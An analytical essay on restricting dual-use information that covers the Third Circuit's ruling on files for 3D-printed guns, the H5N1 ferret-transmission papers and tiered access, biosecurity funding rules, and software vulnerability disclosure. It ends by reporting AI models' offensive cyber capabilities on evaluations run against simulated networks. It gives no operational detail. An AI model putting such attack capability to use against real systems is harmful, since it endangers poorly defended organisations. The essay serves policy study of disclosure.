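Defense Distributed challenged New Jersey's law restricting files for printing guns, together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. They lost on 12 February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for all three judges that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

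The First Amendment requires the state to justify restricting a file only if the amendment covers that file. A covered file is not always protected, because the state's justification may succeed.

The company had argued that all code is speech and that its files were protected as information. Krause answered that an act does not become speech just because someone could learn from it. Robbing a bank can teach others how to rob one, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. A rule that all code is speech would also cast doubt on laws against spreading ransomware, software that locks victims' files to extort money from them.

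Krause also compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information. This comparison is less convincing, because a pilot has to read and interpret a chart. If a chart falls outside the First Amendment because people rely on it to do something, a written gunsmithing manual might too. It would then hardly matter that a machine can run the file.

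To decide whether the First Amendment covers a particular piece of code, a court must now consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is in a form that people read or one meant for machines;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- the purpose it serves, which may be to perform a function, express an idea, or both;
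- what it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not explain how to weigh these considerations against one another, and the court did not apply them to the gun files. In its complaint, the company listed many kinds of file, including some that New Jersey does not restrict, such as plain-text notes about firearms laws. It did not identify which files could run a printer, or explain how people used them and what they learned from them. It asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", but the judges wanted supporting facts. The trial court had offered the company a chance to add some, and the company declined.

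The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are expressive, whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were, or whether the law is a prior restraint or restricts too much speech. It did reject a claim that the law was too vague to follow. It also dismissed a claim based on the right to bear arms, because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the law had stopped any of them from printing a gun.

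Supporters of gun control have read too much into the ruling. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) claims the court confirmed that states may restrict these files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026) is more accurate. It complains that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and gaps in the record, although the plaintiffs could have tried to fill those gaps.

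A better-prepared plaintiff might show that the First Amendment covers the files. Wilson's wish to defeat gun control probably would not be enough, since a political motive does not turn every act into speech. Evidence that designers read, criticise and improve one another's models would help more. New Jersey's law also restricts that exchange, because it applies to any file that can program a printer to make a gun, "irrespective of any other uses it may have".

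### Encryption, DVDs and the order of the questions

Defense Distributed relied on three older cases, which Krause thought gave it less support than it claimed. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. He had written it in source code, which people can read but which has to be converted into object code before a computer can run it. The Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. A dissenting judge called such code a building tool. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision is not binding.

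The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which involved another professor and the same export rules. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison, arguing that a score has no purely functional use, while code can make a machine perform a task that expresses nothing.

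*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a man who posted code for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit treated his source code and object code as speech because another programmer could learn from them. It still upheld the federal law against distributing the code, reasoning that the law targeted the code's capacity to unlock DVDs. New Jersey could likewise argue that its law targets the files' capacity to print guns, so it might win even if a court accepted that the files were speech.

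The Sixth and Third Circuits differ mainly over which side must make its case first. *Junger* requires the state to justify its law under intermediate scrutiny, which roughly means showing that the law serves an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Under the Third Circuit's test, the publisher must first show that the code communicates something. Blackman and Flores object that this could force a publisher to supply expert technical detail before the state has to give any reasons. They also point out that courts first treat incitement and threats as speech, despite their practical effects, and then ask whether the state may punish them.

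This is a good argument for *Junger*'s order, because a state with strong reasons for restricting gun files loses little by having to state them. But governments might also have to defend routine rules about software that nobody uses to express anything. The choice matters well beyond guns, since courts may have to decide whether other files that computers run, such as AI model weights, are speech. Two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled, a federal trial court in Florida adopted its test in another case and refused the plaintiff temporary relief.

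Defense Distributed asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case on 10 August 2026, in petition 26-184. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of 2 December, it listed no decision on whether the Court would hear the case. Defense Distributed also asks whether the New Jersey court should have returned the lawsuit to Texas, where it began. The justices could take up that question without addressing the test for code.

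### Whether restriction is futile once people have copies

Blackman and Flores report "millions of downloads" of the files Defense Distributed published in 2012–2013 and briefly in 2018. This is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller number would make the files impossible to recall, since anyone who kept a copy can pass it on. Other publishers also offer files. According to San Francisco's lawsuit, an online library called Gatalog offers code for more than 150 printed guns and accessories. A critic can reasonably ask what New Jersey gains by forbidding one company to send residents something they can get elsewhere.

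Police records are a better, though imprecise, guide to the danger than download counts, because many people who download a gun file never print it. The gun-control group Everytown found 20 cities with five years of figures on printed guns. Police in those cities recovered 32 at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025). In New York City, the number rose from 33 to 123 in one year. Printed guns were still a small share of the guns that police recovered.

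National figures don't separate printed guns from other homemade ones. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* counts 92,702 suspected homemade weapons that police recovered and traced from 2017 to 2023, including devices that convert ordinary guns to automatic fire. Everytown (2026) calculates that these made up 4 percent of all crime guns traced in that period. Because the total also includes guns built from kits of commercially made parts, printed guns must have been a smaller share, unless police failed to recognise many of them. In California, where police recover about 11,000 homemade guns and conversion kits a year, officials have said guns built from kits are far more common than printed ones.

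Some of the increase may be due to better counting. The ATF attributes the growth in traced homemade guns partly to police learning to identify them, and it improved its system for recording printed ones only in August 2024. But small numbers can grow quickly. Police traced 1,629 homemade guns of all kinds in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) compares the rise in printed guns to the early spread of gun kits.

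The harm a file does also depends on its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. An adult who can legally buy a factory-made pistol gains little from a file for a single-shot plastic one. David Pucino, a lawyer at the gun-control group Giffords, told reporters that printed guns are spreading fastest where gun laws are strictest. If he is right, the files matter most to the people a legislature has most reason to worry about, those whom other laws have kept from getting a gun.

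Some people who would misuse the files will get them whatever the law says. In 2021 investigators in Wisconsin found memory cards containing gun designs in the home of a convicted felon who was printing guns in his basement and trading them for methamphetamine. A man who already risks prison for making the guns is unlikely to be put off by a law against sharing files, and he can probably get copies from other people in the trade.

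Some people might give up if they couldn't get a working file from the first few websites they tried. Suppose 100 people in a state would print a gun and use it in a crime if the files were easy to find, but 40 of them would drop the idea if they had to search for long. A law that made the search harder could prevent 40 crimes even if every copy stayed online. If only two people would drop the idea, the law would hardly justify the burden on designers and hobbyists. The objection that such laws are futile therefore depends on how many people would give up this easily, which can't be determined from counts of recovered guns.

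Age is a weak clue to whether someone with a homemade gun acted on impulse. People under 25 had 39 percent of the homemade guns traced in 2022 and 2023 for which police knew the holder's age, up from 33 percent in the previous five years. Some of them may have acted on impulse, but young people can also be determined. This spring San Diego police found printed guns and spools of plastic in the home workshop of a 16-year-old whom the Los Angeles Times describes as a would-be school shooter. Police believe he intended to sell the weapons.

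Defense Distributed's lawsuit is evidence that the law has some effect. The company now screens its customers and refuses to send files to unlicensed people in New Jersey, and members of the Second Amendment Foundation complain that they can't freely receive them. If copies were as easy to get elsewhere, these members would have lost little. They can answer that they obey the law and criminals don't, so New Jersey is keeping the files from the wrong people. The law may not stop someone like the Wisconsin felon, but it is less obvious that it wouldn't stop an angry teenager who has never bought anything illegal.

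These figures don't show how many people the law has stopped, because none of them compares New Jersey with similar states before and after 2018. The increase in New York City does not show that such laws fail, because New York's legislature was still considering a bill to restrict the files in April 2026.

Governments can also try to control printers and plastic, but these, unlike plutonium, are cheap and have many innocent uses. San Diego County is suing Polymaker, a maker of printing plastic, for allegedly marketing its product to Californians for building illegal guns. A proposed California law would require printers to block gun parts, but critics, including makers of film props, say it is too broad. Unlike New Jersey's ban on distributing the files, such measures could stop someone who already has them, but they would also burden people who have never wanted to print a gun.

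The futility objection is weakest for designs that nobody has published yet. New Jersey can't recall the Liberator's files, but the threat of prosecution might persuade a designer to keep the files for a better gun off the internet, or to share them only with licensed manufacturers. The threat would be less likely to deter a designer who publishes anonymously or from abroad, and once published, the new files would be as hard to recall as the Liberator's.

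## Bird-flu experiments and tiered access to biological findings

In late 2011 the US government had a chance to restrict dangerous information before it spread, whereas New Jersey restricted files for printing guns only after people had been copying them for years. Two teams of virologists had made a dangerous bird flu spread between mammals and had written papers explaining how, but no journal had published them yet. The government's advisers recommended publishing the results without the methods and giving the full details only to scientists who needed them. Both papers nevertheless appeared in full the following year.

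The virus, H5N1, had worried health officials since it first infected people in Asia in 1997. About 60 percent of the people known to have caught it had died, although doctors may have missed mild cases. It rarely passed between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so easily.

### What the teams reported

Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, sent his to *Nature*. Both worked with ferrets, because flu in ferrets resembles flu in people in some respects. Each team reported that relatively few genetic changes enabled a virus to pass between ferrets through the air. Neither team set out to measure how contagious or deadly the new virus was, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

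According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier was responding to respected virologists who had thought H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* adds that all the mutations in his virus already occurred in natural strains, though not all in the same strain, so a similar virus might already have been evolving in nature.

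The journals recognised that someone might misuse the papers, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, to review them. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised leaving out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the members' explanation. They feared that the details could help a person, an organisation or a government make a similar virus for harmful purposes, and thought this danger outweighed the benefits of full publication. They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. It was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

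In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to contain a data hazard while accepting an idea hazard. Its members thought people should know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, so that governments could prepare for a strain that evolved this ability naturally. The board could hardly have kept this secret anyway, since Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September.

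### Why vetted access failed

The US government promised to build a system for giving the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss what to do with the papers. The group included both lead researchers and representatives of the US institute that had funded their work, according to the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service (*WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012).

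The group could not settle who would run a system of controlled access, who would qualify, or how laboratories in many countries would keep the details confidential. National and international laws made such a system harder to set up quickly, and the group thought public health needs were urgent. It concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, although controlled access might be useful in future.

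Some participants pointed out that the teams had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. Better administration would not have solved this problem. It is a good reason to doubt that redaction would have stopped a government with experienced virologists. Redaction might still have hindered a less experienced group, because working out a method takes time and tacit knowledge that such a group may lack.

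Secrecy also created a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO's member states had agreed that countries would share flu viruses and the recipients would share the benefits. A country that had supplied samples might reasonably resent an American committee deciding whether its scientists could read the results.

### The second vote

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read revised versions of the papers, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. They unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, after he had clarified some scientific points.

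NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board changed its position. The majority now thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New information about viruses in the wild had also persuaded them that knowing the mutations might improve surveillance. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka similarly said that the board had come to understand the public-health implications better.

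Based on Fouchier's data, the six dissenters thought his virus had become airborne and seemed as dangerous as the strain it came from. They also doubted that the findings would soon help anyone. Wild viruses might evolve differently, so officials who focused on Fouchier's mutations could miss more important ones.

The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about biology and surveillance, not about academic freedom. The majority said it would have to think again about any paper that explained how to make a virus both lethal and airborne. Both sides wanted the government to set up controlled access, and the board expected more findings that would need it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

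### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government went further than the American one and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. European export rules cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and Dutch officials thought these rules applied to his methods. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he sent the paper without a licence. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

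Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the district court's ruling in the summer of 2015. According to slides published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2021), the appeal court held that Erasmus had no case because it already had its licence.

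The appeal court therefore left open whether a state may require a licence for a scientific paper. A researcher who obtains a licence may have nothing to challenge in court, but publishing without one risks prison. Defense Distributed faced a similar prior restraint under the State Department's export rules, although US officials refused to let it publish its files, whereas Dutch officials allowed the paper to be published.

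### The experiment and the paper

Some critics of the H5N1 work objected to publishing the papers, and others to doing the experiments. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can kill people without anyone choosing to use it, so the objection to the experiments does not depend on a later choice. The objection to publishing usually does, because critics mainly fear that a reader will decide to make a weapon. Publication can also lead to accidents, since other laboratories may repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes that the board considered this risk in 2011 but treated it as secondary.

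A person can object to the experiments without objecting to their publication, or the reverse. Someone might think that Fouchier should never have made his virus but that, once he had, health officials everywhere needed to know what to look for. Someone else might trust his laboratory but not every reader of *Science*. Withholding the papers would not have destroyed the viruses, which already existed when the board met.

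The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid set out a general framework for such cases before the dispute, in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (2007). They explain that a well-meaning researcher faces a dilemma because of "the potential actions of others", such as terrorists or hostile governments. They start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and freedom of inquiry are both valuable, but hold that special considerations can defeat it. To find the hard cases, they use a list of "experiments of concern" from the US National Research Council. The list includes making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it can infect, both of which the H5N1 teams did.

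Miller and Selgelid (2008) conclude that scientists should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for misuse is great. But they hold that a practice can be unethical without being a fit subject for a law.

A mousepox experiment shows why reviewing experiments in advance is not enough. Australian scientists who were trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice accidentally created a strain of the virus that killed even vaccinated animals. A committee reading their proposal might have seen only a plan for pest control. Once the scientists knew what they had made, they still had to decide whether to publish the result. They published it in 2001.

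### Weighing lives saved against lives lost

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem*, the philosopher Thomas Douglas offers a way to compare the dangers with the benefits. A decision-maker lists what might happen under each option, estimates how likely and how good or bad each outcome is, and chooses the option with the best probability-weighted total.

In Douglas's simplified flu example, a scientist can start a project that has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The project would save an expected 2,500 lives but cause an expected 5,000 deaths, so the scientist should not begin. Douglas assumes that nobody else would make the discovery.

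The same method can separate the decision to experiment from the decision to publish. The first two rows below use Douglas's figures. The last two use invented figures for a scientist who finishes the project but gives the details only to vetted colleagues.

| Choice | Chance of vaccine | Chance of attack | Expected lives saved, minus lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not do the experiment | 0% | 0% | 0 |
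| Do it and publish everything | 50% | 5% | −2,500 |
| Do it and restrict the details, but they leak easily | 20% | 4% | −3,000 |
| Do it and restrict the details, and they rarely leak | 20% | 1% | 0 |

If the details leak easily, the scientist should not have done the experiment, but once it is done, the scientist should publish, because secrecy delays the vaccine and barely hinders an attacker. If the details rarely leak, restricting them is much better than publishing them. The positions of the WHO group and the board's first recommendation roughly correspond to the first and second assumptions, respectively.

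Nobody knows the real probabilities. In Douglas's example the project breaks even at a 2.5% chance of an attack, and no expert could reliably tell a 2% risk from a 5% one. Douglas accepts that such estimates will often be wrong. He considers the objections that people's risk estimates are predictably biased, that careful calculation takes time and money, and that no single scale captures everything that matters. He replies that a decision-maker can treat the calculation as an imperfect guide, or follow simpler rules that usually lead to the same choice. People who decide by intuition have biases too, and writing down the numbers may make those biases easier to notice.

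Another objection is that many people are averse to risk. If publication is equally likely to lead to a benefit of 100 or a harm of 100, its expected value is the same as that of doing nothing, but they would prefer to do nothing. Risk aversion favours caution when doing nothing is safe. It gives less guidance about H5N1, because withholding the findings was also risky if a natural pandemic was coming.

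### The case for openness

Health officials hoped to use the H5N1 findings to notice dangerous changes in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines. Fouchier argued that countries that detected his mutations should act aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks. These uses are a strong reason to give the details to flu laboratories, which tiered access was supposed to do. They support publishing the details to everyone only if there is no other practical way to reach those laboratories, and the WHO group concluded that there was none.

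Fouchier also thought terrorists would not bother with his virus, because they had much easier ways to cause harm. That may be true of a small group, but it is less reassuring about a government that employs skilled virologists, and the board had worried about governments as well.

Scientists publish their methods partly so that others can check their results. This usually carries little risk, but every laboratory that repeated the H5N1 work would have had its own stock of a dangerous virus. An independent team could have checked the results without the methods becoming public, either by examining the original data or by repeating the experiment in a laboratory with equally good safeguards.

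Some scientists claim more broadly that they may pursue and share knowledge without judging how others will use it. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism. He thinks its best defence is that society can divide moral work, with scientists making discoveries and other people managing the consequences. But he concludes that this supports only a very weak version of the view, with little practical importance for dual-use research. The defence also fails if nobody is managing the consequences. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that the US government announced routine reviews of federally funded research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins only the day before the board's second vote.

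Restricting the experiments also has drawbacks. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that scientists cannot understand the danger from H5N1 in cattle by studying only existing viruses, because pandemics come from viruses that evolve. It also says that cautious regulation and public hostility since COVID-19 have discouraged research on altered viruses. These points support allowing the work in secure laboratories more than they support publishing every detail.

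### Tiered access in practice

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under the kind of arrangement the board had wanted in 2012. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues tested software that companies use to flag synthetic DNA orders containing sequences linked to dangerous toxins and viruses. They found that the software could miss dangerous proteins that AI design tools had altered. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins, so they did not show that the altered versions would still be harmful.

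The researchers told the people who could fix the problem long before they told the public. These included government officials, makers of screening software and companies that synthesise DNA, and some of the companies' staff became co-authors. Together they developed patches, after which the software caught on average about 97 percent of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work.

The published paper describes the weakness in general terms and reports how much the patches helped, but leaves out sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds this material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Researchers can apply for access by giving their identity, affiliation and purpose. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes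 confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the scheme. Under the rules, IBBIS can release material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS could not continue.

This arrangement avoided several of the problems that the WHO group had been unable to solve. An organisation was ready to hold the data, and the journal agreed to the terms. The details were needed most by a fairly small number of firms, rather than by flu laboratories all over the world. Those firms could reduce the danger before readers heard about it, whereas nobody could have made people immune to H5N1 in a few months.

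One problem from 2012 remains. The team used design tools that anyone can download, so a skilled reader could try to repeat the study without asking IBBIS. The patches therefore probably protect the public more than the secrecy does, provided that DNA companies install them and check their orders. IBBIS is also not fully independent, because one of its staff helped write the paper. If it refused access to a critic who wanted to test the team's claims, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the refusal was justified.

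### From papers to funding

Since 2012, American policy on dangerous biological research has concentrated on which experiments the government funds rather than on what journals publish. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for research that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

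In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a policy that combined the existing rules and was due to take effect a year later. It divided the research into two categories. Category 1 covered work on many dangerous agents and toxins whose results someone could directly misuse. Category 2 covered work likely to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and needed an additional review by the federal department funding it.

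On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as research that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible. It directed agencies to stop funding such research in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. It set deadlines of 120 days for revising or replacing the 2024 policy and 90 days for doing the same with federal guidance on screening DNA orders. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

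The National Institutes of Health then asked grant holders to identify affected projects, and suspended dozens of them that summer. The September 2025 deadline for the new policy passed without one being issued. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan had also proposed requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen both orders and customers.

Unlike suppressing a paper, refusing to fund an experiment can prevent accidents as well as misuse, and it doesn't require a court to approve a prior restraint. But it doesn't directly restrict privately funded work, for which the order asked officials to develop a separate strategy. A broad definition of what can't be funded can also halt useful studies, and the researchers then can't produce the results that might show the work was worth doing.

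### Who should decide

In 2012, two journals, an American advisory board, a WHO meeting and the Dutch government helped decide what would happen to the H5N1 papers. None had clear authority over the others. Douglas suggests that a committee of scientific, health and security experts could weigh such risks with less effort than each scientist could alone. The scientists could then continue their research unless it violated a regulation.

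A committee may still favour the interests of its members or of those who organise its meetings. The WHO group included the researchers who wrote both papers. After the board's second vote, one of its members, Michael Osterholm, complained that the National Institutes of Health had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure that would make such decisions easier to check. The proposal is for AI safety research, but much of it would suit biology. Researchers could publish everything, publish with redactions, share sensitive material with vetted people, or delay its release. To restrict anything, they would need approval from a committee that included at least the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. Research used to justify major decisions would need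 a more formal body with standing members and recorded minutes. The committee would have to state in writing:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it could do
- whether measures such as redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- what level of disclosure it has chosen
- when, or under what conditions, it will reconsider.

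A public log would then list the kinds of material the committee had withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the members who signed. Anyone who thought the restriction too broad, or the committee too close to the researchers, could challenge the decision. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have to be people who took no part in the first decision.

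Navaie's rules would have improved the H5N1 process in some ways. The board published its reasons, signed by its members, but its first recommendation set no date for reconsidering and left the government to work out how vetted scientists would get the details. The rules would also have let a critic ask for a second review by different people, whereas in March 2012 the board reviewed its own advice.

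Surprisingly, the written statement does not require the committee to estimate what people would lose if it withheld the material. Navaie treats openness as the default, which gives the benefits of publication some weight. But the board changed its mind partly because it learned more about those benefits, and a committee that records only the dangers could easily miss such a change. Douglas's method would require the committee to consider both the benefits and the dangers.

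An entry in the public log saying that a particular laboratory has withheld its methods for altering a virus would show a hostile government where to look. Navaie argues that a committee can reveal that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating its purpose. That will usually be true, but in cases like this the committee could describe the material more vaguely, or delay the entry and let an independent auditor see it in the meantime.

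Biology would also need a similar committee to review experiments before they begin, since a log of withheld papers does not prevent laboratory accidents. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to make new hypotheses almost free to generate, while physical experiments remain slow and expensive. If they are right, reading every proposal could overwhelm reviewers, but they might still manage to examine the dangerous ones that someone wants to test in a laboratory.

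## Software vulnerabilities and the AI models that find them

Bruce Wittmann's team told DNA companies about the weakness in their screening software and helped them fix it before telling the public. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have long worked in a similar way. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things the program's owner never allowed, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. An exploit is a working way to use that mistake.

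A description of a vulnerability helps attackers, but the software's maker can also use it to fix the flaw. Once users install the fix, the description no longer helps anyone attack them, whereas people can't be made immune to nerve gas in this way. The harm from publishing a vulnerability therefore depends on how quickly makers and users act, as well as on what attackers choose to do.

### From discovery to installation

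A vulnerability that an honest person finds usually goes through five stages:

1. Discovery. Someone notices the flaw. If attackers exploit it before its maker knows about it, specialists call it a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.
2. Private report. The finder tells the company that makes the software. If the software is open source, meaning that anyone may read and reuse its code, the finder tells its maintainers, who are often volunteers.
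3. Patch. The maker writes a correction, tests it and releases it.
4. Publication. The finder or the maker describes the flaw in public.
5. Installation. Users update their copies, which can take some of them months or years.

People disagree mainly about when to publish a flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details immediately. Users can then stop using the software, and embarrassment gives its maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, but attackers learn about it before there is a patch.

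Indefinite secrecy, in which the finder never publishes the flaw, protects users only if nobody else finds it and the secret never leaks. According to press reports, the US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years to use it for spying. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit a month later. In May, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals that had not installed the patch.

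Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports a flaw privately but sets a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to release a patch. Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a maker meets that deadline, the team waits 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway, and it warns makers of this in its first report to them (Google Project Zero, 2019).

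Publishing a flaw that a software company has not patched by the deadline exposes its users to attack so that companies will take future deadlines seriously. This is hard to justify to those users, who did nothing wrong. But if the people who find flaws always extended the deadline, a company could leave its customers exposed for as long as it liked without telling them.

### What happens after publication

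In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș measured how attacks on software flaws change once the flaws are made public. They searched records of files downloaded by 11 million computers for malicious files that had appeared before the flaws they exploited were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. These attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

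Both sides can use this result. Victims of the early attacks were undefended for most of a year because the flaws were secret, but publishing the flaws let far more attackers exploit them. The study covered only flaws that attackers had already found, so it doesn't show how often a flaw stays unknown to attackers when its finder keeps quiet, which a defender of secrecy would most want to know.

Attackers have since become faster. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), the Google-owned security firm Mandiant estimated that they took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five in 2023. Skilled attackers can often work out a flaw from its patch, so waiting 30 days to publish the details gives only limited protection to users who are slow to install the patch.

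Finders can also reveal that a flaw exists without describing it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, partly so that fixes reach users sooner (Willis, 2025). *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), by a security writer with mixed feelings about the change, lists the contents of the early notices, and none of them explains the flaw. The notice is still an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because attackers can learn from it which product is worth searching.

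The AI company Anthropic avoids that hazard by publishing a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but people can use it later to check that they have not changed. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) lists the hash first and names the software only when the disclosure period ends. Navaie's public log of withheld research might show a hostile government where to look, and using hashes partly solves that problem. Outsiders can see how many of the listed flaws are still secret and how long Anthropic has withheld them, but they can't yet judge whether it should.

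### The tests that led to restricted models

An AI model that finds vulnerabilities is more useful to an attacker than a single vulnerability report, because it can supply exploits for software that no researcher has examined. It also reduces the need for tacit knowledge, as a 3D printer does for someone making a gun. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to release it to the public.

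The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

AISI also built a simulated company network where a successful attack takes 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a separate simulation based on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network attack in 6 of 10, according to AISI results quoted in *Anthropic Claude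 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That uncertainty offers little reassurance to small organisations, whose networks are the most likely to resemble those in the test.

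OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for cyber abilities. Under the company's safety rules, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

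OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also got Astra to build working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. This evidence is detailed, but it comes from OpenAI, which sells the model.

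### Who received the models

Anthropic distributed Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The launch partners were to use the model for defence, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. It offered up to $100 million in free use and set prices of $25 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (those it writes).

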